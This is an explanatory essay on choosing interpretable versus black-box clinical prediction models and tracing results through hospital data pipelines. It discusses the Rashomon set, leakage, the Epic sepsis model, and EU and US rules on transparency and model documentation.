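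## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained black box

A hospital can avoid unfaithful explanations by choosing a model that does not need one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for doing so. Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop RiskSLIM, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the black box.
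2. If the imitation were perfect, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box.
3. Every such explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where.
4. For many problems with tabular data, an interpretable model is just as accurate.
5. In those cases, using a black box with an explanation adds a risk of error and gains nothing.

### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

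An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor does not know which group a patient is in. Even an explanation that always agrees may cite features the black box does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

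This reasoning applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not to narrower statements. For example, "With two lactate tests instead of four, the predicted risk would fall from 30% to 8%" is entirely true of the five-leaf tree and much shorter than the tree. Analysts can make equally exact statements about a black box by running it again with changed inputs.

Rudin objects that such statements leave out too much. Suppose our 72-year-old has just had a seizure, which can briefly raise lactate. In the logistic regression, the doctor can see that lactate added 1.2 to the log-odds and work out that without that contribution the risk would be about 7% instead of 19.8%. A single counterfactual about the number of tests would not give the doctor this estimate. But the doctor could also get one from a black box if the software let them enter a normal lactate value.

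Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximate. They point out that doctors' own explanations often fail to match how they reached a judgement, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. The comparison with science is weaker than it looks, because physicists know at what pressures the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, whereas a doctor looking at a LIME plot rarely knows whether it is accurate for that patient.

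Rudin also warns that complicated models make input errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. This is a reason to use few features, and it counts equally against a readable model with thousands of terms.

### Why many models can be about equally accurate

It may seem too convenient that a readable model should happen to match the best black box. The explanation lies in the Rashomon set, the collection of models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set by a limit on the training loss, which we can write as

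loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

where f is any model of the kind under consideration and ε is the extra loss that the analyst will tolerate.

Noise enlarges the set of models that perform almost equally well. Suppose 30% of patients with identical records deteriorate and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The best possible prediction is 30%, with an average logistic loss of 0.611. Predicting 25% gives a loss of 0.617, only 1% higher, so models with noticeably different predictions can have nearly the same loss. Now suppose every patient with a certain pattern on a scan has the disease. Lowering the prediction by the same five points, from 99% to 94%, makes the loss six times as large.

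Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) add in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that analysts' choices enlarge the effect. Noise makes complicated models perform worse on new patients, so analysts turn to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model because simple functions can approximate complicated ones. For example, a step function with only a few steps can lie close to a smooth curve for lactate. If the set is large enough to include every function near the curve, it includes that step function. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives mathematical conditions under which large Rashomon sets contain simple models.

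This makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists, but somebody still has to find it. One practical sign that such a model exists is that several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single small decision tree reached about 72% accuracy, comparable to the best opaque models, on credit-scoring data that the company FICO released for a competition on explaining black boxes.

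Models that perform equally well on average can still disagree about individual patients. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. Within each group of 50, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, all but two were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Yet networks of one design disagreed on 1.2% of blood-cell images, and networks of another disagreed on 50% of breast ultrasounds.

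A perfectly faithful explanation of one network would not reveal that an equally accurate network gives a different diagnosis for the same case. This strengthens the case for choosing a model that experts can examine, since accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of these networks over the other. Lockfisch and colleagues instead propose running many networks and sending the case to a human expert when they disagree, which makes the predictions more reliable but the system even harder to interpret.

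### The case for putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London is the most influential opponent of requiring explanations, according to Blackman and Veerapen's review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. London argues that doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why. Lithium, for example, stabilises mood, but how it does so remains uncertain. Theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

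London therefore wants hospitals to judge a model by rigorous tests of its results, as they would a drug, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Choosing a less accurate model leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. If 500 patients deteriorate in a year and an interpretable model detects 76% of them instead of 80%, with the same number of false alarms, it misses 20 more people.

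Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that models work less reliably in new settings than drugs do. A drug that works in a trial will usually work in similar patients elsewhere, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras or patients differ. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but it could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Some networks that detected covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders.

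Blackman and Veerapen reply that these are faults in the training data and testing, and that an explanation does not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. They are right that a readable model also needs local testing. But the covid-19 networks had performed well in tests, so accuracy figures alone would not have exposed the problem, and someone had to find out what the networks were basing their predictions on.

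London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. London's argument gives no reason to oppose that rule, because it concerns interpretable models that are less accurate than the black box. The dispute is over cases where the black box performs better. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that interpretability may be worth losing some accuracy even in those cases, because clinicians may prefer a system they can understand.

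### Other arguments for and against explanations

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Apart from accuracy and informed consent, the main arguments were:

| Issue | For requiring explanations | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Patients need reasons in order to appeal, and opacity can hide bias | Testing can detect bias, and the clinician can give reasons for the final decision |
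| Disagreement | A doctor cannot resolve a dispute with a model that gives no reasons | The doctor can weigh its output against all the other evidence |
| Liability | Doctors cannot defend following or rejecting an unexplained output | Courts ask whether the doctor acted reasonably, not whether the doctor understood the machine |
| Feasibility | A simplified explanation can still be genuine, as in the rest of science | Reducing millions of numbers to a readable account loses too much |
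| Discovery | Explanations may reveal unknown biological relationships | Plausible but false mechanisms have led doctors to harm patients |

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that these arguments rule out black boxes that make decisions on their own, but not those that advise a clinician. They compare advisory black boxes to clinical guidelines, in which about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is only partly fair, because a doctor can read a guideline's conditions and see that it was not written for a particular patient, but can't do this with an unexplained score.

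They also argue mathematically that explainability can never improve performance. Explainable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot beat the best model overall. This is correct, but the best explainable model may perform just as well, as Rudin claims it often does. The argument also concerns the best possible model, while a hospital gets the one its developers manage to find with limited data. When there are few patients to learn from, restricting the search to simple models can produce a better model.

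### What readability costs in accuracy

For tables of patient data, choosing an interpretable model appears to sacrifice little predictive performance on average. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found no advantage for machine learning over logistic regression in 145 comparisons at low risk of bias. The average difference in AUROC, measured on the log-odds scale, was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). If logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.80, this range would put machine learning between 0.77 and 0.83. Machine learning's apparent superiority came from the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, where it led by 0.34 on the same scale, enough to raise an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85.

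Hu and colleagues think typical clinical data favour logistic regression because the datasets are often small and noisy, with few features and a yes-or-no outcome. They cite a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many outcome events per feature as logistic regression did to perform stably.

Some readable models are stronger than logistic regression. Additive models matched or slightly beat opaque ones in predicting pneumonia deaths, readmissions and admissions to intensive care. Stricter limits on a model reduce performance more. For example, RiskSLIM's whole-number scores averaged 0.06 below logistic regression in the AgentScore tests.

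The largest gap so far in favour of a black box is eCART's lead of 0.066 over the National Early Warning Score. That comparison did not include an additive model trained on eCART's data, so it shows only that eCART beats a simple bedside score. An interpretable model might achieve some or all of the same lead.

A newer challenge comes from tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on many tables. Some, such as TabPFN, make predictions for a new dataset by reading its rows as examples, without further training. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that TabPFN v2 outperformed all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. TabICL matched it and can handle 500,000 rows, and TabPFN 3 can handle a million.

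These results count against the strongest version of Rudin's position. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that complex neural networks have made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't". Yet TabPFN v2, a neural network, came first in a benchmark on tabular data. Its rank does not show how many more patients a hospital would identify correctly, though, and its lead over a good additive model could be too small to matter in patient care.

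### Images, waveforms and text

A raw ten-second heart tracing with 12 leads, each measured 500 times a second, contains 60,000 numbers. The heartbeat falls at a different moment in each recording, so the 4,000th number has no fixed meaning and a weight for it would be useless. A neural network can learn its own features from raw recordings like this. Hu and colleagues consider machine learning clearly superior for medical images and text.

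Rudin partly agrees, but attributes the difference to noise. Two patients with the same record can have different outcomes, but there is no such uncertainty about whether a photograph contains a chair. Noise does not depend entirely on the type of data, however. Predicting readmission from a discharge letter is noisy even though the input is text. A network may be needed to read the letter, but it may predict readmission little better than a simple model given the same facts.

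Extra complexity does not always help with images, either. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million:

| Type of image | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% |
| Eye scans (OCT) | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% |

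The larger network gained 4.4 points on two tasks and almost nothing on the others. But even the smaller network is far too big for anyone to read, so the table provides no evidence in favour of simple models.

For images, the realistic alternative to a black box is a network with some readable parts. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from, although the example given uses images of birds rather than medical scans. Grote considers such hybrids more promising for medicine than strictly simple models. However, the comparison inside a prototype network remains opaque, as the example of similar shadows showed.

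Another option is for a person or program to measure named findings first, then enter them into an interpretable model. The seizure-risk score 2HELPS2B does this with EEG recordings, but it cannot use any pattern its designers left out.

### How to compare the two fairly

Developers should give both models the same features from the same patients and tune both with equal effort. Rudin criticises comparisons of a decision-tree method from 1984 with a modern deep network. More than half of the studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review did not clearly report how they had tuned their models. It is also a mistake to train a method that needs a lot of data on a few hundred patients and conclude that complexity never helps. Developers should also train each model several times, since Lockfisch and colleagues found that random starting weights alone could change accuracy by up to 16%.

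AUROC alone is not enough. In the 2019 review, 56 of 71 studies did not report calibration, and only one reported clinical utility. A common measure of utility is net benefit:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ patients) − (false alerts ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where t is the predicted risk at which the hospital sends an alert. If t is 20%, the last part is 0.25, so four false alerts cancel out one true one. Here is an invented result for 1,000 patients:

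| Model | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 60 | 140 | 0.025 |
| Additive model | 58 | 136 | 0.024 |

The difference of 0.001 is equivalent to one extra true alert per 1,000 patients with no extra false ones. Before seeing the results, the hospital should make a clinical judgement about how much loss readability justifies. Suppose it accepts a loss of up to 0.002. The additive model seems to meet this limit, but if the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.001 to 0.004, the true loss could be twice the limit. The hospital would need data from more patients to tell whether the model meets it.

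A small study can miss a large difference between two models, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that they perform equally well. If a model is right on 90 of 100 test scans, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 82% and 95%.

A comparison on a fixed dataset can also undervalue readable models. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. However, this is one project described by an advocate of interpretable models, and post-hoc explanations have also exposed data errors.

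Rudin's more modest proposal is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This seems sensible for tabular data, where a good additive model is easy to build and often hard to outperform.

### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains three relevant provisions:

- Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately.
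- Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and overrule it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 apply to most AI medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU's medical device rules. The device must also require assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. Article 86's right to an explanation is narrower, because it applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public health care. A patient whose doctor used an AI device to read a scan would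 not normally have this right. Some lawyers find a broader right to explanation in the EU's data protection law, but Blackman and Veerapen note that the key wording is in a non-binding part of that law.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Freshfields reports that the amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of these duties but left medical devices fully covered. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new power for the European Commission to resolve overlaps between the Act and the rules for particular products, so the details could still change.

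The EU AI Act does not rank interpretable models above post-hoc explanations. Article 14 refers to available "interpretation tools and methods", which could include SHAP or a heat map, and the Act sets no test of whether the resulting explanations are faithful to the model.

Under a 2016 law in the United States, software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images or signals.

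The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The FDA advises developers to describe the inputs, method, underlying data and validation results in plain language. It does not require an interpretable model, and software that fails the review condition is regulated as a device rather than banned. Developers of a readable model for tabular data may still find it easier to avoid device regulation. A deterioration alert might be regulated as a device even if its model were readable, because the FDA also considers whether clinicians have time to review the basis for the alert before they must act.

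## Tracing a result back through the data pipeline

A doctor can read every weight in a logistic regression without learning where its inputs came from. In the additive model, the invented 72-year-old has a predicted risk of 19.8%, partly because the pipeline counted four lactate tests in 24 hours. Suppose these are the four records:

| Row | Blood taken | Result | Source | Specimen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
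| 1 | 02:10 | 3.4 mmol/L | Laboratory system | A17 |
| 2 | 02:10 | 30.6 mg/dL | Copy in an older ward system | A17 |
| 3 | 09:40 | 3.0 mmol/L | Laboratory system | B52 |
| 4 | 09:40 | 27.0 mg/dL | Copy in an older ward system | B52 |

One mmol/L of lactate is about 9 mg/dL, so rows 2 and 4 repeat rows 1 and 3 in different units, and staff took blood only twice. If the pipeline merges records that share a specimen number, the count falls from four to two, the log-odds fall from −1.4 to −1.8, and the risk falls from 19.8% to 14.2%. A hospital that sends alerts at 15% would send one only if the records were not merged.

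Neither the model's weights nor SHAP would reveal this rule. The model adds 0.2 for each test it receives, whether or not the test is a duplicate. If the comparison patients average two tests, SHAP attributes +0.4 to the test count when the pipeline sends the model four tests and 0 when it sends two. Both explanations are faithful to the model.

Whether 14.2% is the correct figure depends on how the developers prepared the training data. If most tests appeared twice there, the model learned its weight of 0.2 from doubled counts, and the correct input is four. The hospital therefore has to know which rule the developers used in training and which one its own software uses now.

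### Do data lakes make results less transparent?

Some computer scientists trace problems of this kind to the way organisations store data. A traditional data warehouse gives data a fixed structure before storing them, whereas a data lake keeps them in their original form and analysts supply the structure when they use them (schema-on-read). Che and Duan (2020), in *On the Logical Design of a Prototypical Data Lake System*, criticise existing data lakes for "low explainability" and cite a warning that a growing lake without a clear structure turns into a "data swamp".

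For the lactate records, for example, a warehouse team would have to choose one unit and one definition of a test before anyone used the data. In a data lake, each analyst makes those choices, so one could count four tests and another two, and explaining the difference would require comparing their programs.

Che and Duan argue from the design of data lakes and warehouses, not from a direct test, which would put the same records into both and count how many results an auditor could trace in each. Their paper also supports a good argument for lakes, because it describes warehouses as discarding raw data or moving them to separate storage. If a warehouse converted every lactate result to mmol/L and discarded the originals, nobody could later see that rows 2 and 4 had come from another system. Che and Duan's own solution is a better data lake, with a catalogue that records every change to the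 data and their structure, so their criticism is about lakes that lack such a catalogue.

The evidence that long pipelines cause errors is better. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025), Albu, Gao and colleagues list more than forty problems drawn from other publications and their own projects, and warn that data preparation becomes more error-prone as it becomes more complex. The list shows that these errors happen, but it doesn't measure how often.

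A long pipeline can be easier to trace than a short piece of manual work. Rahman, Nandi and Hebert (2020), in *Amplifying Domain Expertise in Clinical Data Pipelines*, note that many clinical experts transform and analyse data in Excel. An analyst could delete rows 2 and 4 from a spreadsheet and save the file, leaving no record of the deletion. If a pipeline removes those rows with a written rule, the rule remains available to check, and if the pipeline also keeps lineage, anyone can find the deleted rows.

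The spreadsheet's one advantage is that a clinician can open it and look at the patients' data. For a study of forty people, a carefully kept spreadsheet may be easier to check than code that the clinician cannot read. But working by hand is not feasible for a score that software recalculates every 15 minutes.

### From the analyser to the feature

A lactate result typically goes through seven steps before it reaches a model, though hospitals may combine them or change their order.

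| Step | What someone decides | What can disappear | How an error might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Which tables and dates to copy | Tests stored elsewhere | A sudden drop in the number of tests |
| Linkage | Which records belong to one patient | The original identifiers | One patient with two dates of birth |
| Unit conversion | Which unit to use | The result as the laboratory reported it | A cluster of values nine times too high |
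| Cohort selection | Which patients to include | The excluded patients and the reasons | Another team gets a different number of patients |
| Labelling | What counts as deterioration, and when it starts | The clinical judgement behind the label | Patients who received emergency treatment but have the label "stable" |
| Imputation | What to enter for a missing value | The fact that nobody measured it | Many patients with exactly the same value |
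| Feature construction | Which results to count, and over what period | The individual results and their times | More tests than blood samples |

The order of the steps can matter as much as the decisions. Suppose the pipeline merges records with the same time and number. If it does this before converting the units, it treats 3.0 and 27.0 as different results and the count stays at four, whereas converting first gives a count of two. Albu and colleagues recommend checking tables for identical records, but that check would miss these duplicates because their units and sources differ.

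**Extraction and linkage.** Hospitals rarely keep all their data in one database. Maletzky, Böck and colleagues, in *Lifting Hospital Electronic Health Record Data Treasures*, describe a project at a university hospital in Linz, Austria, that used ten years of records from more than 150,000 patients. Most of the data came from three systems. One stored bedside monitor readings with the bed and time but no patient identifier, so the team had to work out who was in each bed when each reading was taken. If staff recorded a transfer half an hour late, the next patient's readings could end up in the previous patient's record.

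Albu and colleagues suggest comparing dates of birth when linking two systems. This would catch many wrong matches but cannot work for a monitor that stores no personal details. They also point out that a blood test from the day before a planned admission may be recorded under an outpatient visit. A query that copies only inpatient data would leave it out, and a researcher who received the finished table would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

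The most dangerous unit errors produce believable numbers. A lactate of 9 mg/dL is about 1 mmol/L, which is normal. If the pipeline ignores the unit, the model receives 9 mmol/L. A check for impossible values would let this through because a critically ill patient could have a lactate that high.

Small differences in how staff record information can accidentally exclude patients from a cohort. Albu and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that for a time contained the misspelling "centraal" for "central" in the name of a catheter. A search for the correct spelling would miss patients whose catheter was recorded under the misspelled name.

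In 2017, Johnson, Pollard and Mark tested whether other researchers could use a study's published description to select the same patients. They took 28 studies that predicted death using the MIMIC hospital records and tried to rebuild the patient groups for 38 experiments. In half of the experiments, their group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest difference was 11,767 patients. They acknowledged that they might not have reproduced every study accurately, but these differences are too large to ignore. Even if all 28 studies had used fully interpretable models, readers would often have been unable to tell which patients the models described.

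Records often lack the outcome that developers want to predict, so the developers choose a substitute label. The Linz team used low blood pressure as a sign of deterioration in intensive care. A model trained on this label learns to predict low blood pressure and could miss a patient whose breathing is failing. Its test results would not reveal the problem, because the test labels would not count such patients as deteriorating either.

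Diagnosis codes are another common substitute. Coders usually assign them after the patient has left, mainly for billing, and do not record when the illness began. Albu and colleagues consider the codes generally unsuitable for predicting sudden events during a hospital stay.

Suppose nobody had measured our patient's lactate and the pipeline imputed the ward average of 1.5. The explanation would include a contribution from lactate, as if there had been a test. An extra feature that marks the value as missing would prevent this misunderstanding and preserve the fact that staff did not order the test.

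**Feature construction.** "Latest lactate" can mean the most recent sample or the most recent result in the record. Staff took our patient's second sample at 09:40, but suppose the result, 3.0, reached the record at 10:25. A doctor looking at 10:00 would have seen the earlier result, 3.4. If the developers later rebuild the 10:00 prediction from stored data and sort the results by sample time, the model receives 3.0, which was not yet in the record at 10:00.

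### Information from the future

That last error is a form of leakage, and it can make a model look more accurate in testing than it will be on the ward. Leakage can also come from how developers choose patients. If they select heart patients by the diagnosis codes that coders assign after discharge, the hospital cannot identify the same group while the patients are still there. Duplicate records are another source of leakage. If an extraction copies one admission twice under different identifiers, one copy may go into the training data and the other into the test data, so the model is tested partly on an admission it was trained on.

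The hospital knows the number of lactate tests when the model runs, so using it is not leakage. But the number partly reflects what staff already suspect, like the test timings that Agniel and colleagues studied, so its meaning can change. If the hospital introduced a lactate test every six hours for everyone over 70, the additive model would add 0.8 to the log-odds of patients nobody was worried about. Lineage that included the reason for each test order would help an analyst find the cause of the higher predictions.

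Doctors' notes are especially prone to leakage because they contain plans. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) studied 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery. Their model read clinical notes and predicted whether the patient would go home the day after the operation, which happened in 438 stays. For those stays, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery, but these still contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". Using SHAP, they found that words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the strongest influences on the model.

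The researchers then hid the influential words that were on a list of discharge-related terms and retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged.

| | Original model | After hiding the words |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The new model ranked patients slightly less well, but its probabilities were more accurate. The study is a useful example of SHAP helping developers find a fault. However, it did not test hiding random words for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from hiding words in general. In the paper's example, the software hides "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled"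 but leaves "home". Some of these phrases may also be legitimate for the model to use, because a surgeon's plan is real information if it is in the record when the model runs.

The description of the pipeline reveals a problem that SHAP did not. For patients who stayed longer, the researchers removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. The data could therefore include notes from several days after surgery for a patient who stayed five days, but not for one who went home the next day. A hospital could not apply this filter to a current patient, because it depends on the discharge date, which the model is supposed to predict.

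Models that used coded data instead of notes did even better, with an AUROC of up to 0.95, and according to SHAP they relied mainly on procedure codes and demographic data. Cho and colleagues consider this clinically plausible. But Albu and colleagues warn that staff often enter procedure codes for billing after the procedure, sometimes at the end of the stay. If that happened at this hospital, the best models used information that would arrive too late for the prediction. A procedure code looks reasonable in a SHAP plot, unlike the word "discharge", so detecting the leak would require checking when staff entered each code.

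### The Epic sepsis model

Timing was also central to the best-known failure of a commercial clinical model, Epic's sepsis model. Like Epic's deterioration index, it was a form of logistic regression whose details the company kept secret. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

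Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. In 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data.

Antibiotic orders are a poor basis for an early warning because a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already. A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, tested the original model on 77,582 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers included all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after staff had shown signs of treating sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, the AUROC fell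 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

If Epic had published the weights, doctors could have seen that antibiotic orders raised the score. Many would probably have found this sensible, since patients with sepsis need antibiotics. They would have had to compare the time of each order with the time of the alert to recognise the problem. Publishing the weights would have helped outside researchers, but they would still have needed the hospital's data to find out how late the warnings came.

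### Keeping a record that people can follow

For our patient, a useful lineage record would contain:

- the four original results, with their times, units, sources and specimen numbers
- the two results that the pipeline removed, and the rule it used
- the version of the pipeline's code
- the number that the pipeline sent to the model, and the model's version

Lineage software often records only which tables and columns feed into a feature. From this record, an analyst can see that the test count comes from the laboratory table, but not that two of this patient's four rows were duplicates.

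Storing lineage for every value takes space. Epic's deterioration index uses 31 measures and runs every 15 minutes, so it uses 2,976 values per patient per day. A hospital could instead save the code and rerun it when someone questions a score. This works only if the database also keeps old values. If the laboratory corrects a result at noon and overwrites the original, rerunning the code in the afternoon will not reproduce the morning's score.

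*A Roadmap for Automating Lineage Tracing* (Luo, 2021) proposes letting doctors go from a feature in an explanation to the small part of the patient's record that produced it. Luo calls this drilling through. The software would use the database query behind the feature to find the relevant rows, then display their most useful columns in date order.

In Luo's example, the explanation for a patient includes two asthma-related emergency visits in the past year. Such a patient may have had more than 100 encounters with the health system in that time, so an ordinary search cannot easily find the right two. The drill-through display would show that the visits were in February and October and that their main diagnoses were fainting and a viral infection. The query counted both visits because asthma appeared somewhere among their diagnosis codes. A doctor who saw this might reasonably doubt that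 the visits were evidence of badly controlled asthma.

The display has to include the records the pipeline removed as well as those it used. Otherwise, a doctor who opened our patient's test count would see two results and no sign that the pipeline had applied a merging rule.

Common formats make it easier to define features consistently across hospitals. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging health records, and OMOP is a standard layout for research databases. With either one, two hospitals can share a written definition of "lactate tests in the past 24 hours". But someone still has to convert the local records into the format. Maletzky and colleagues found that this took at least as much work as the later steps that general-purpose tools can handle. The conversion can also lose information. If it leaves out the specimen numbers, two lactate tests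 stored as four records will look like four properly coded tests, with no reliable way to identify the duplicates.

Developers should keep every version of the code and test it on examples with known answers. Here, a test could feed in the four rows and check that the count is two. Albu and colleagues also recommend using exactly the same pipeline when the model is in use as in training. They warn against correcting too many errors by hand. If a researcher manually deletes duplicates from the training data, the live system will still send duplicates to a model trained without them.

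Written documentation should record the reasons that the code doesn't show, such as why the developers used low blood pressure as a label. Brereton, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science*, found no consensus on the best way to document clinical models. The literature they reviewed recommends traceability requirements and common standards. Documentation can also become out of date, so a hospital should use it as a guide to the pipeline and check important points against the code.

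### What American software companies must disclose

US federal rules have required some of this documentation since January 2025, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. It applies to federally certified electronic health record software, which hospitals need for certain Medicare programmes. If the software offers a predictive tool, the developer must give users 31 facts about it, known as source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several of these attributes, including the tool's developer and funding, its intended use, the demographic data it uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to open a plain-language version of the attributes from within the software.

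The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to remove these "model cards" in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which would have deleted 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule deletes only 14 criteria but still removes the model cards. Developers will also no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools under this programme. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms that the rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and that most of it takes effect two months later.

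According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the rule, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters pointed out that the cards mainly serve the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety.

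The commenters have the better argument on this point. How often clinicians open the cards is a poor measure of the cards' value, because a committee choosing between two sepsis models needs a description of the training data even if a ward doctor has little use for it. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so a federal nondiscrimination rule is their only minimum standard.

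The cards still would not have solved our patient's problem, because they describe a tool in general and none of the listed attributes required the developer to trace a particular patient's test count. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A hospital that does this should also ask for the rules on duplicates, missing values and timestamps, and for access to value-level lineage.

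The same commentary gives an example of what hospitals can learn by keeping their own records. In a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this because Medicare had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit.

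### Does lineage help clinicians?

There is little direct evidence that clinicians benefit from being able to trace a result back to its source data. Luo argues that this ability, called drill-through, would save them time and improve their decisions, but presents it as a plan for research. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from AI. The professionals mostly asked for explanations of individual outputs, such as heat maps and lists of important features. In one Brazilian study, oncologists said they wanted more traceability so that they could see how the system had produced its results. Doctors who say they want traceability may still not use it during a busy shift.

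Clinicians may be more useful earlier, while developers are still building the pipeline. Rahman and colleagues argue that a clinical expert can spot mistakes in combined data much faster than an engineer who does not know the field. They note that explainability research has concentrated on the model's final output, although experts are also needed when a team selects and cleans the data. A laboratory specialist who looked through fifty patients' lactate counts would probably notice that many were exactly twice the number of samples. Developers could then correct the rule once, so that ward doctors would not each have to discover the error.

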